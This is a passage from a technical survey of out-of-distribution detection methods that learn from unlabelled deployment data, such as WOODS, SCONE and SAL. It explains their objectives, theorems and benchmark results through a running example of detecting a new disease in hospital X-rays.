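ERD's AUROC is about 0.10 lower on both splits than in Țifrea and colleagues' experiments. The rarer outliers are a likely cause, since Choi and colleagues found that all of these methods improved as the share of outliers rose, but the networks also differed. On CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and one outlier in every six pool images, none of the pool methods gave a clear benefit. A single classifier that never used the pool had a higher AUROC than ERD and a slightly higher AUROC than DCM, and DCM also lowered the accuracy on known classes from 78.3% to 71.8%.

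### The need for many labels

Neither paper tested ERD with only a few hundred labels, and there is reason to expect it to fail. With 25 labels per class, as in STEP's CIFAR-10 experiments, and the pool from Țifrea and colleagues' split, there would be 25 deer with the correct label and about 500 with the wrong one. The wrong label would then be easier to learn, so each copy would assign its arbitrary label to both deer and outliers, and the copies would disagree on both.

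The hospital could use a smaller pool, but with 250 labels, keeping Țifrea and colleagues' ratio of eight labelled images to each ID image in the pool would limit the pool to about 30 ID images. Giving the labelled images more weight instead would make the network fit those 250 images more closely, but it wouldn't provide examples of the forms of a known disease that they lack. DCM has the same difficulty. Its proof assumes that every ID image in the pool also appears in the labelled set, which is far from true when the hospital has labelled only a few hundred X-rays. Early stopping would also be less reliable. In the split experiments it used another 5,000 labelled images, whereas with a validation set of 100, a single image changes the accuracy by a percentage point.

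## Learning from data collected in deployment: WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced WOODS in 2022 for pools collected in deployment. Like ERD and DCM, it trains against the whole pool. ERD and DCM rely on the labelled images to counteract the wrong training signal they give the pool, while WOODS explicitly limits how many labelled ID images the detector may flag as OOD. It applies the Neyman-Pearson approach of Blanchard and colleagues to a neural network that also makes the diagnoses. Its main competitor is Outlier Exposure, an older method designed for known outliers.

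### Outlier Exposure and contaminated outliers

Outlier Exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained classifier on labelled ID data and a separate set of outliers. With $C$ classes, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x)\Big]$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$, $y$ is the correct class and λ is 0.5 for images. The second term is lowest when all classes get equal probability. The outlier score is the confidence-based one from the first section.

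The training outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers, but they need to be varied. When Hendrycks and his co-authors exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, its average precision was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and adding more barely helped. Artificial outliers made by adding noise to images didn't work, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

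They also removed every CIFAR image from their web collection. The hospital can't clean its pool this way, because it doesn't know which X-rays show known diseases. If it uses the pool as the outlier set, training also makes the classifier less confident about known diseases, as with DCM. With π = 10%, the viral cases have a total weight of only 0.05, a tenth of what a clean outlier set would have. An ideal network could still separate the two groups, but the useful part of the training signal is weak and the rest interferes with learning to diagnose known diseases.

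### The WOODS problem

WOODS uses the free energy $E(x)$, the same score as SeFOSS, and flags an image if its energy is zero or higher. For pool images $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_m$ and labelled images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\quad &\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}[E_\theta(\tilde x_i)<0]\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbb{1}[E_\theta(x_j)\ge 0]\le\alpha,\\ &\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L_{\text{cls}}(x_j,y_j)\le\tau\end{aligned}$$

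Here θ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first line is the share of the pool that the detector accepts. The constraints limit the false-alarm rate to α and the classification loss to τ. In the experiments, α is 5% and τ is twice the loss of the classifier before fine-tuning.

Without the constraints, flagging everything would be the best solution. The table shows how the false-alarm limit prevents this in a pool of 900 known cases and 100 viral ones.

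| Known cases flagged | Viral cases flagged | Pool images accepted | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0 | No |
| 180 | 100 | 720 | No |
| 45 | 100 | 855 | Yes |
| 45 | 60 | 895 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |

A detector within the limit can flag at most 45 of the 900 known cases. Once it has flagged 45, it can accept fewer images only by flagging more viral cases. Like Blanchard and colleagues' method, WOODS doesn't require the value of π. It also doesn't require identifying which pool images are outliers, which later methods such as *Medix* try to do.

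Flagging known cases in the pool also improves the objective, so training with WOODS pushes the detector to use the whole allowance even if it could catch every viral case with fewer false alarms. In a week without the new disease, the solution that best meets the objective would still flag 5% of patients. The argument also assumes that the detector flags known cases equally often in the pool and in the labelled set. A network that had memorised the labelled images could flag the entire pool without breaking the limit.

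### Losses that a network can minimise

The objective and the false-alarm limit count images, and a small change in the network's weights usually leaves a count unchanged, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. WOODS replaces each count with an average of smooth losses:

$$\ell_{\text{pool}}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{wE(x)}},\qquad \ell_{\text{in}}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wE(x)}}$$

The slope $w$ is learned along with the network. With $w$ = 1, a pool image has a loss of 0.12 at an energy of 2 and 0.88 at an energy of −2. For labelled images, these two losses are swapped. The WOODS paper prints both exponents with the opposite sign, which works only if $w$ is negative. The later SCONE paper uses the signs given above.

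The limit on the smooth loss is looser than the original limit. Every flagged ID image has a loss of at least 0.5, so an average loss of 5% guarantees only that the false-alarm rate on the labelled images is at most 10%.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

WOODS enforces the limits by adding penalties to the pool loss. If the penalties were too weak, the network would ignore the limits, and if they were too strong, it would neglect the outliers. The augmented Lagrangian method adjusts them during training. If $u$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit, the penalty is

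$$\psi_\beta(u,v)=\begin{cases}uv+\frac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } v+\beta u\ge 0\\[2pt] -\frac{v^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each limit has its own multiplier $v$ and penalty weight β. After every pass through the data, WOODS raises $v$ in proportion to the remaining violation. WOODS also multiplies β by 1.1 or 1.5 if the violation exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

Suppose π is 10%, the network already catches every viral case, and the false-alarm limit is the only constraint. Let $v$ start at 0, with β = 1. Raising the false-alarm loss by one percentage point lowers the pool loss by 0.9 points, because 90% of the pool is ID. The penalty grows at a rate of $v+\beta u$, which reaches 0.9 only when $u$ = 0.9. The network would therefore do best with a false-alarm loss of 95%, which means flagging nearly everyone. With a step size of 1, WOODS then raises $v$ to 0.9. Any violation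 now adds more to the penalty than it takes off the pool loss, so the best false-alarm loss drops to the 5% limit. In actual training, the change is less clear-cut because the network doesn't reach the best solution between updates.

### What the theory covers

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a smooth-loss version of Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee. The proof uses the identity $\ell_{\text{pool}}(x)+\ell_{\text{in}}(x)=1$, which holds for every image. The average pool loss therefore splits into a part from missed outliers and a part from accepted ID images, just as the accepted share of the pool does.

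The result applies to two known classes. It assumes that some network achieves the lowest possible outlier loss with a false-alarm loss of exactly α while also meeting the classification limit. With high probability, the solution found from $n$ labelled and $m$ pool images then satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\text{outlier loss}&\le \text{best possible}+\frac{c_1}{\pi}(\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_m)\\ \text{false-alarm loss}&\le\alpha+c_2\,\varepsilon_n\\ \text{classification loss}&\le\tau+c_3\,\varepsilon_n\end{aligned}$$

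where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. The false-alarm bound depends only on the labelled sample, as it does in the corrected version of Blanchard and colleagues' theorem.

The error terms ε shrink with more data only if the networks considered can't fit random labels well. Deep networks usually can, so the bound is uninformative for them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues reply that WOODS restricts the network in practice by penalising large weights, starting from a trained classifier with a small learning rate, and requiring accurate classification at the same time. These restrictions are reasons for optimism, but the proof doesn't include them.

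Another way to prevent memorising is to train far fewer weights. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (Thieu, Zhang and Bai, 2026) uses a similar objective to recognise images made by the generator DALL·E 3. It trains only a linear classifier on 768 fixed features from CLIP, a large pretrained network. The classifier learns to reject unlabelled internet images, while its loss on a limited labelled set is allowed to rise to about twice the starting value. This improved detection of images from difficult generators that were absent from the labelled data. However, the labelled set also contains real images and images from other generators, so training starts with known examples of what to reject.

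### Experiments with WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used half of each CIFAR training set, 25,000 images, as labelled data and drew the pool's ID images from the other half. The table shows FPR95 on CIFAR-100 with π = 10%. In each row, the pool and the test set contain different outlier images from the same source. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

| Outliers | Mahalanobis, no pool | Outlier Exposure on the pool | WOODS |
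|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 57.5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| LSUN, resized | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| LSUN, cropped | 91.2% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Textures | 39.4% | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| Places365 | 88.8% | 60.2% | 37.9% |
| Average | 59.6% | 18.9% | 11.5% |

Most of the improvement over the inductive detector comes from having the right outliers in the pool, since even Outlier Exposure reduces the average miss rate by about 41 percentage points. WOODS reduces it by another seven points, mainly on textures and scenes. Its accuracy on ID images is 74.8%, compared with 71.7% for Outlier Exposure and 76.0% for the original classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 3.8% for WOODS and 7.4% for Outlier Exposure. All of these outliers come from other datasets, so the results don't show how well WOODS would detect unseen classes of the same dataset, which were much harder for ERD to detect.

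In a second experiment, the pool contained CIFAR-100 images and random web photographs. The table gives FPR95 on new web photographs (seen outliers) and its average over the five datasets above (unseen outliers).

| π | Outlier Exposure, seen | Outlier Exposure, unseen | WOODS, seen | WOODS, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
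| 20% | 65.4% | 64.7% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 53.1% | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 44.3% | 45.0% | 45.6% | 46.6% |

With a clean outlier set (π = 100%), Outlier Exposure is slightly better than WOODS. Both methods get worse as the share of ID images grows, but Outlier Exposure gets worse much faster. This is good evidence that the constraints help when the outlier set is contaminated. At π = 5%, though, WOODS's miss rate on unseen outliers is almost the same as the Mahalanobis method's, which doesn't use a pool.

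WOODS did about as well on unseen outliers as on seen ones, probably because random web photographs are so varied. A pool whose only outliers are viral pneumonias would help less with detecting a fungal infection. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested a version with a small separate network for the outlier score, which lowered the average FPR95 on seen outliers from 11.5% to 7.8%. They expect this version to do worse on unseen outliers, because the energy score works reasonably well even before training on a pool, while a new network starts untrained.

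WOODS was tuned on known outliers from the same source as those in the pool. The hospital wouldn't have such outliers, but an appendix describes an alternative that needs only held-out ID images and a held-out part of the pool. The hospital would choose the candidate detector that accepts the smallest share of the pool while staying within the false-alarm limit.

### When known inputs change in appearance

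Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, extend WOODS to pools that also contain known classes with a changed appearance. Their pool has three parts:

$$P_{\text{pool}}=(1-\pi_c-\pi_s)P_{\text{in}}+\pi_c P_{\text{changed}}+\pi_s P_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the hospital's pool of 1,000 images contains 400 known cases from the old scanner, 500 known cases from a new scanner and 100 viral cases. All the labelled images come from the old scanner. The false-alarm limit allows WOODS to flag only about 20 of the 400 old-scanner cases, but it doesn't restrict flagging of the 500 from the new scanner. The optimal solution to the training problem flags the new-scanner cases too, because they count as outliers under the basic mixture model.

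Bai and colleagues tested these proportions with CIFAR-10 as ID data, noisy CIFAR-10 images as changed data and images of house numbers as outliers. WOODS flagged 58% of a held-out pool, although outliers made up only 10% of it. Raising the energy of the noisy images also lowered the class outputs that the classifier uses to recognise them. WOODS classified only 52.8% of noisy images correctly, compared with 75.1% for a classifier trained without the pool.

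Their method, SCONE, makes one change. The false-alarm constraint requires labelled images to have an energy below a negative margin η, not just below zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbb{1}[E_\theta(x_j)\ge\eta]\le\alpha$$

The threshold for pool images stays at zero, and setting η = 0 gives WOODS. If the labelled images have energies below −10, the energy of a noisy version can differ somewhat and still be well below zero.

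A proposition makes this precise for two classes. Suppose that every changed image has features within a distance δ of some ID image of the same class. Suppose also that the difference between the two class outputs changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that every ID image meets the margin and has the correct class. Then SCONE accepts and correctly classifies every changed image if

$$\eta<-\log 2-\tfrac12L\delta$$

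For example, with $L$ = 2 and δ = 3, η must be below −3.69. At η = −4, the class outputs for an ID image differ by at least 6.6. The change to the image can reduce this difference by at most 6, so the correct class still has the higher output.

However, by the same calculation, any outlier within δ of an ID image also gets a negative energy, so SCONE accepts it. If viral pneumonia images differ less from bacterial pneumonia images than the new scanner's images differ from the old scanner's, a margin large enough for the new scanner guarantees that SCONE accepts the viral pneumonia images too.

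The experiments show a milder form of this trade-off:

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 | Share of held-out pool flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% | 58.5% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% | 17.3% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 16.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary ID images stays at about 95% throughout. FPR95 overstates how well WOODS would work in practice, because the threshold depends only on ordinary ID images, so false alarms on noisy ones don't count. Bai and colleagues choose η without outlier labels by looking for the sudden drop in the last column, which suggests that the detector has stopped flagging noisy images.

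The size of the trade-off depends on the type of change. On images seen through frosted glass, SCONE raised accuracy from WOODS's 38.2% to 69.3%, while FPR95 rose from 1.6% to 12.8%. On out-of-focus images, WOODS was already 94.8% accurate, so SCONE gained almost nothing, and FPR95 rose from 0.9% to 11.2%. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3%, but FPR95 rose from 10.5% to 27.1%.

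WOODS and SCONE both used 25,000 labelled images for fine-tuning, but they may have indirectly used more labels. According to Bai and colleagues, the pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier used for the baseline results in both papers was trained on the complete training set. If WOODS and SCONE also started from this classifier, they indirectly used all 50,000 labels, including those of the ID images in the pool.

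Conditions may also keep changing after training. In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SCONE deteriorates when this happens, and added a penalty for sudden changes in confidence from one period to the next. The penalty generally improved accuracy on noisy images as photographs changed gradually over the years, but its effects on outlier detection were mixed. It didn't help when the data changed abruptly, as they would with a new scanner. It also treats changed ID images as a separate dataset, whereas in the hospital's pool they are mixed with the outliers.

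### A test on plant diseases

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested WOODS on photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. The classifier had 8,527 labelled training images. The pool contained 1,505 more leaf photographs and 1,600 images of unrelated objects, so π was about 52%. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from datasets that weren't in the pool.

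Three of the competing methods trained on the same 1,600 object images, but with labels marking them as outliers. One learned an extra class for the outliers. The other two were Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning, which pushes ID images towards low energy and outliers towards high energy. Another competitor used no outliers and gave the classifier a separate yes-or-no output for each class, like OpenMatch's detectors. The table shows AUROC for each type of outlier.

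| Method | Outliers in training | ID accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra outlier class | Known | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Known | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Outlier Exposure | Known | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| WOODS | Unlabelled, in the pool | 91.6% | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Separate class outputs | None | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
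| Classifier's confidence | None | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |

WOODS ranks below all three methods that use known outliers. It clearly beats the ordinary classifier but is only about as good as separate class outputs, which need no pool and give higher accuracy. Shah expects WOODS to improve with more outliers in the pool and thinks outliers would often make up more than 50% of the data that deployed systems collect. This seems unlikely for the hospital, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect most deployment data to be ID.

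WOODS may have done poorly partly because it is hard to train. In Shah's first attempts, the penalty weight for false alarms grew past 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID images rose from −8 towards zero. Shah attributes this to the pool loss dominating the training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which a larger penalty weight strengthens the false-alarm limit, so the implementation may have contributed. Training became stable after Shah slowed the multiplier updates a hundredfold, raised α from 5% to 10% and capped the penalty weight at 5. Shah had limited computing power and tried only a few settings for each method.

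The extra outlier class scored almost perfectly, which suggests that this test is easy for a method that knows which training images are outliers. Such a method may only have to learn what photographs of apple leaves look like. A new disease on the same leaves would be a much nearer outlier than a flower, but the study didn't test one. The study also left out SCONE, because the training images already varied so much in colour and position that further changes made the leaves unrecognisable.

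## Filtering outliers by their gradients: SAL and Medix

WOODS trains against the whole pool and relies on a false-alarm limit to stop the detector from flagging known diseases. SAL (Separate And Learn), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2024, first picks out the pool images most likely to be outliers. It then trains a detector to separate the labelled images from only these candidates. Medix follows the same two steps with a different filter. Both filters measure how much training on each pool image would change the hospital's classifier.

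### The gradient of an unlabelled image

A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The gradient of the loss on one image has an entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. If the gradient is long, training on the image would change the network a lot.

Calculating a loss requires a label, which pool images lack, so SAL uses the classifier's own prediction as the label. In a network's final layer, the gradient then has a simple form. If the layer receives features $f$ and gives class $c$ a probability $p_c$, the gradient for that class's weights is

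$$\nabla_c=\begin{cases}-(1-p_c)\,f & \text{if } c \text{ is the predicted class}\\ p_c\,f & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a tuberculosis X-ray probabilities of 0.98 for tuberculosis and 0.01 each for bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs. The gradient is then the features multiplied by −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. A viral X-ray might get 0.60 for bacterial pneumonia, 0.30 for tuberculosis and 0.10 for healthy lungs, so its gradient is the features multiplied by −0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. If the two images have features of similar size, the viral gradient is about 21 times as long.

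However, the filter will probably miss a viral case that the classifier confidently calls bacterial, because such a case has a tiny gradient. Du and colleagues use the gradient for the weights of the penultimate layer, where confident predictions also produce small gradients. SAL depends on the predicted labels. Replacing them with random labels raised its average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 1.9% to 57.4%.

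SAL compares the gradient for each pool image with a reference gradient $\bar\nabla$, the average gradient over the labelled images, computed with their true labels. Training pushes this average towards zero, so it is usually small.

### The top singular vector

Next, SAL looks for the direction in which the pool's gradients deviate most from the reference. This is the top singular vector $v$ of the matrix that holds all the deviations. Among all directions $u$ of length 1, it has the largest sum of squared projections:

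$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_{x\in\text{pool}}\big\langle \nabla\ell(x,\hat y)-\bar\nabla,\;u\big\rangle^2$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted label of $x$, and $\nabla\ell(x,\hat y)$ is the gradient of the loss with that label. An image's filtering score is its own squared projection on $v$:

$$\tau(x)=\big\langle \nabla\ell(x,\hat y)-\bar\nabla,\;v\big\rangle^2$$

For example, suppose the network has only two weights and the pool has ten images. After subtracting the reference gradient, eight known cases lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point. Two viral cases lie at (3, 4) and (4, 3). The squared projections add up to 29 on both the horizontal and the vertical axis. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right they add up to 53, the most for any direction, so $v$ is (0.71, 0.71). Each known case then scores 0.5 and each viral case 24.5.

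SAL sets a threshold $T$ so that a large share of the labelled images, such as 95%, score below it. If $T$ is 1 here, the two viral cases become the candidate outliers.

The method depends on the outliers having enough influence on $v$. Suppose instead that the eight known cases lie at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and both viral cases at (0, 4). The viral cases are further from the reference, but the squared horizontal projections sum to 72 and the squared vertical ones only to 32, so $v$ is horizontal. The known cases each score 9 and the viral cases 0. With these positions, $v$ would point towards the viral cases only if they made up more than 36% of the pool.

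In their main experiments, Du and colleagues calculate a separate reference gradient and singular vector for each predicted class. This could help with rare outliers. If the classifier labels 100 viral and 100 bacterial cases as bacterial pneumonia, outliers make up half of that group even if they are only 10% of the pool. It made little difference on CIFAR-100, where a single singular vector for the whole pool gave an average FPR95 of 1.7%, compared with 1.9% for the per-class version. Using more than one singular vector made the results slightly worse.

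### Training the detector

The final detector $g$ adds one layer to the trained classifier. It should give labelled images positive values and candidates negative ones, so SAL minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{x\in\text{labelled}}\mathbb 1[g(x)\le 0]+\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbb 1[g(x)>0]$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled images and $C$ is the set of candidates. As in WOODS, smooth losses replace the counts. SAL also keeps training the classifier on the labelled images, so that it can still diagnose known diseases.

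This second step accounts for much of the performance. When Du and colleagues used the filtering score alone to detect test outliers, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 33.6%. The detector does better partly because it can learn from the candidates' features, whereas the filtering score depends on how the original classifier responds to an image.

### What the three theorems cover

Theorem 1 bounds the filter's two errors: $E_{\text{in}}$, the share of the pool's ID images that it wrongly selects, and $E_{\text{out}}$, the share of outliers that it fails to select. Its main condition is that the outliers shift the pool's average gradient. For every classifier with a low enough loss on ID data, the average gradient of the pool must differ from that of the ID data by more than some distance ζ, called the discrepancy. With probability at least 90%,

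$$E_{\text{in}}\le\frac{8\beta R^*}{T}+O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)+O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\right)$$

$$E_{\text{out}}\le\delta(T)+O\!\left(\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)+O\!\left(\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{\max\{d,(A/\pi)^2\}}{(1-\pi)m}}\right)$$

$$\delta(T)=\frac{\max\{0,\,1-A/\pi\}}{1-T/M},\qquad A=0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2-8\beta R^*$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

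| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$, $m$ | Number of labelled images and of pool images |
| $d$ | Number of weights in the classifier |
| $R^*$ | Lowest average loss on ID data that any allowed classifier could reach |
| β | Limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights change |
| $M$ | Upper limit on the filtering score |
| η | A number between 0 and 1 for which $(1-\eta)^2\zeta^2$ exceeds $8\beta R^*$ |

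The first term of each bound remains even with unlimited data. For $E_{\text{in}}$, it reflects known cases that even the best classifier fits poorly. These cases have long gradients, so they resemble outliers. For $E_{\text{out}}$, the first term is large if the outliers hardly shift the average gradient. The other terms are sampling errors, and $O$ omits constants that don't depend on the sample sizes.

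Theorem 2 gives conditions under which δ(T) is small or zero. If $A$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\pi$, then δ(T) is at most $\varepsilon/(1-T/M)$. It is zero for some choice of η if

$$\zeta\ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*}+1.011\sqrt\pi$$

If $R^*=0$, the discrepancy must be at least 0.32 when π is 10% and 0.71 when π is 50%. Du and colleagues measured a discrepancy of 2.49 at π = 50%, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and textures as outliers, and conclude that the condition is easy to meet.

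That conclusion depends on $R^*$ being close to zero. They argue that it can be, because the networks have so many weights. Such networks can reach almost zero loss on their training images, but $R^*$ covers the whole ID distribution, and SAL's classifier gets 26% of CIFAR-100 test images wrong. If β were 1 and $R^*$ only 0.1, the required discrepancy at π = 50% would be 2.51, just above the measured value. The condition must also hold for every classifier with low enough loss, which measurements on particular trained networks can't establish.

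The proof of Theorem 1 also seems to contain a slip. It shows that the outliers' average score is at least about $A/\pi$, then works out how many of them must exceed $T$. The second step divides the scores by $M$ but not $A/\pi$, so the printed bound on $E_{\text{out}}$ follows only if $M$ is at most 1. Under the paper's limits, no gradient is longer than $\sqrt{M/2}$, so outliers that make up half the pool can shift its average gradient by at most $\sqrt{M/2}$. A shift of 2.49 then requires $M$ to be at least 12.4.

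Dividing both by $M$ replaces $A/\pi$ with $A/(\pi M)$, which can't exceed 2π because of the same limits on gradients. When π is 10%, δ(T) is therefore at least 0.8, so the corrected theorem can't guarantee that the filter finds more than a fifth of the outliers, however much data the hospital has.

Theorem 3 concerns the final detector. Its risk $R(g)$ is its average loss on ID images plus its average loss on outliers. With probability at least 89%,

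$$R(g)\le R_{\min}+\frac{3.5L\,\delta(T)}{1-\delta(T)}+\frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta R^*}{\pi\,(1-\delta(T))\,T}+\text{sampling errors}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ is the lowest risk any allowed detector can reach, and $L$ is the largest possible loss on one image. The second term accounts for the risk added by outliers missing from the candidate set, and the third for the risk added by ID images in it. The third term contains the factor (1 − π)/π, which is the ratio of ID images to outliers in the unlabelled pool and equals 9 when π is 10%. The sampling errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$.

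This theorem has the same problem with δ(T). If δ(T) were 0.8, the second term would be 14$L$, but the risk can never exceed 2$L$. The theorems do show that an accurate classifier and outliers that shift the average gradient help a gradient filter, but they don't explain how well SAL works in practice.

### From 25,000 labels to 250

A shortage of labels affects the bounds through $\sqrt{d/n}$. Suppose the classifier has only 2,048 weights, which is tiny for a neural network. Then $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.29 with 25,000 labelled images and 2.9 with 250. The bound on missed outliers divides this by π, so if π = 10% and the hidden constant is 1, the sampling error is 2.9 with 25,000 labels and 29 with 250. Since $E_{\text{out}}$ is a share and can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative in both cases. Reducing the sampling error to 0.1 would take about 20 million labelled images.

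The bound on wrongly selected ID images has no factor of 1/π. If $T$ and the hidden constant are both 1, this bound could still be informative with 25,000 labels, but not with 250. Theorem 1 also requires $n$ to exceed some multiple of $d$, so it may not apply with 250 labels.

The method may still work even if the bound is useless, but there are practical reasons to expect trouble with 250 labels. A network can fit so few images almost perfectly, which leaves them with tiny gradients. If the hospital sets the threshold on these same images, most known cases in the pool could score above it. Setting the threshold on separate labelled images would avoid this but leave fewer for training. The classifier would also be unsure about many ordinary known cases, giving them large gradients like those of outliers.

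The only evidence on small labelled sets comes from a comparison with STEP and TSL. Du and colleagues reran SAL on CIFAR-100 in what they describe as TSL's setup, which would mean 400 labels. With resized LSUN as outliers, SAL had an FPR95 of 0.6%, compared with TSL's 1.8%.

They also repeated the test in which the pool and the test set contain differently processed versions of TinyImageNet, this time with CIFAR-100 as ID data:

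| Outliers in the pool | Test outliers | STEP | TSL | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | TinyImageNet, resized | 72.3% | 57.5% | 43.1% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | TinyImageNet, cropped | 48.7% | 29.5% | 19.3% |

SAL has the lowest FPR95 in both rows. This suggests that it can work with far fewer labels than its theory requires, although in these image sets, cropping and resizing may reveal which images are outliers.

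### SAL against WOODS

The main experiments use the WOODS setup, with 25,000 labelled images, π = 10%, and test outliers from the same source as those in the pool. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100. KNN+ is an inductive detector that scores an image by its distance to nearby labelled images. The WOODS results are for the version that computes the outlier score with a small separate network. The fourth column shows SAL with its filtering score replaced by GradNorm, an earlier score based on the length of a gradient.

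| Outliers | KNN+, no pool | WOODS | SAL with GradNorm | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 32.21% | 0.12% | 1.08% | 0.07% |
| LSUN, resized | 44.86% | 0.07% | 5.16% | 0.02% |
| LSUN, cropped | 40.37% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 0.06% |
| Textures | 46.26% | 9.12% | 50.39% | 5.73% |
| Places365 | 68.30% | 29.58% | 62.07% | 3.53% |
| Average | 46.40% | 7.80% | 23.84% | 1.88% |

SAL's average FPR95 is 5.92 percentage points lower than WOODS's, but nearly 90% of this gain comes from Places365. Both methods miss almost no OOD images from the house-number and LSUN datasets. SAL classifies 73.7% of ID images correctly, compared with 75.2% for WOODS. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 is 0.7% for SAL and 3.8% for WOODS.

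GradNorm works well on the easy outliers but fails on textures and scenes, so the choice of filter matters. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the singular vector contributes, because GradNorm differs from SAL's score in two ways. It measures the length of the whole gradient instead of the gradient's projection onto the singular vector. It also calculates the gradient from the difference between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes, without using a predicted label.

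Du and colleagues also measured the filter's errors at several values of π, using textures as outliers. The fourth column can be calculated from the first three.

| π | Outliers not selected | ID images selected | Outliers among candidates | FPR95 of final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6% |

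In a pool of 1,000 images with π = 10%, the filter would select 70 of the 100 outliers and about 33 of the 900 ID images. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier is more accurate, it selected 83% of outliers and 1.8% of ID images.

The final detector does equally well whether half of the candidates are outliers or nearly all of them. This can happen because the filter's mistakes need not affect FPR95, which allows false alarms on 5% of ID images. Even if the detector learned to flag every ID image of the kind that the filter wrongly selects, it would raise false alarms on at most 4.7%. In the hospital, though, the wrongly selected images would mostly be unusual cases of known diseases, and the detector might keep flagging such patients. In a week without the new disease, the wrongly selected images would be the only candidates.

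SAL also beats WOODS on CIFAR-100 at other values of π. Averaged over the five kinds of outliers, FPR95 was 2.8% for SAL and 9.3% for WOODS at π = 5%, and 1.8% for SAL and 3.6% for WOODS at π = 90%.

### Unseen and near outliers

To test SAL on unseen outliers, Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and put random web photographs in the pool, with π = 10%. On new web photographs, FPR95 was 10.2% for SAL and 19.8% for WOODS. On the five unseen kinds of outliers from the main experiments, it averaged 7.5% for SAL and 9.6% for WOODS. SAL's lead was thus about two percentage points on the unseen kinds, compared with almost ten on web photographs.

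WOODS has a slightly higher average AUROC on the unseen outliers, 0.979 against 0.975, and a lower FPR95 on cropped LSUN. Selecting candidates may help mainly when future outliers resemble those in the pool.

Near outliers are harder for both methods, even when the pool contains them:

| ID data | Near outliers | WOODS: FPR95 | WOODS: AUROC | SAL: FPR95 | SAL: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.9% | 0.933 | 24.5% | 0.956 |
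| First 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | Last 50 classes | 41.3% | 0.897 | 29.7% | 0.931 |

SAL improves on WOODS by 12 to 14 percentage points, a larger gain than in the main experiments. It still misses between a quarter and a third of near outliers, compared with under 2% of the far outliers in the main CIFAR-100 test. The hospital's viral pneumonia is closer to the case in the second row.

### Medix: filtering with a median

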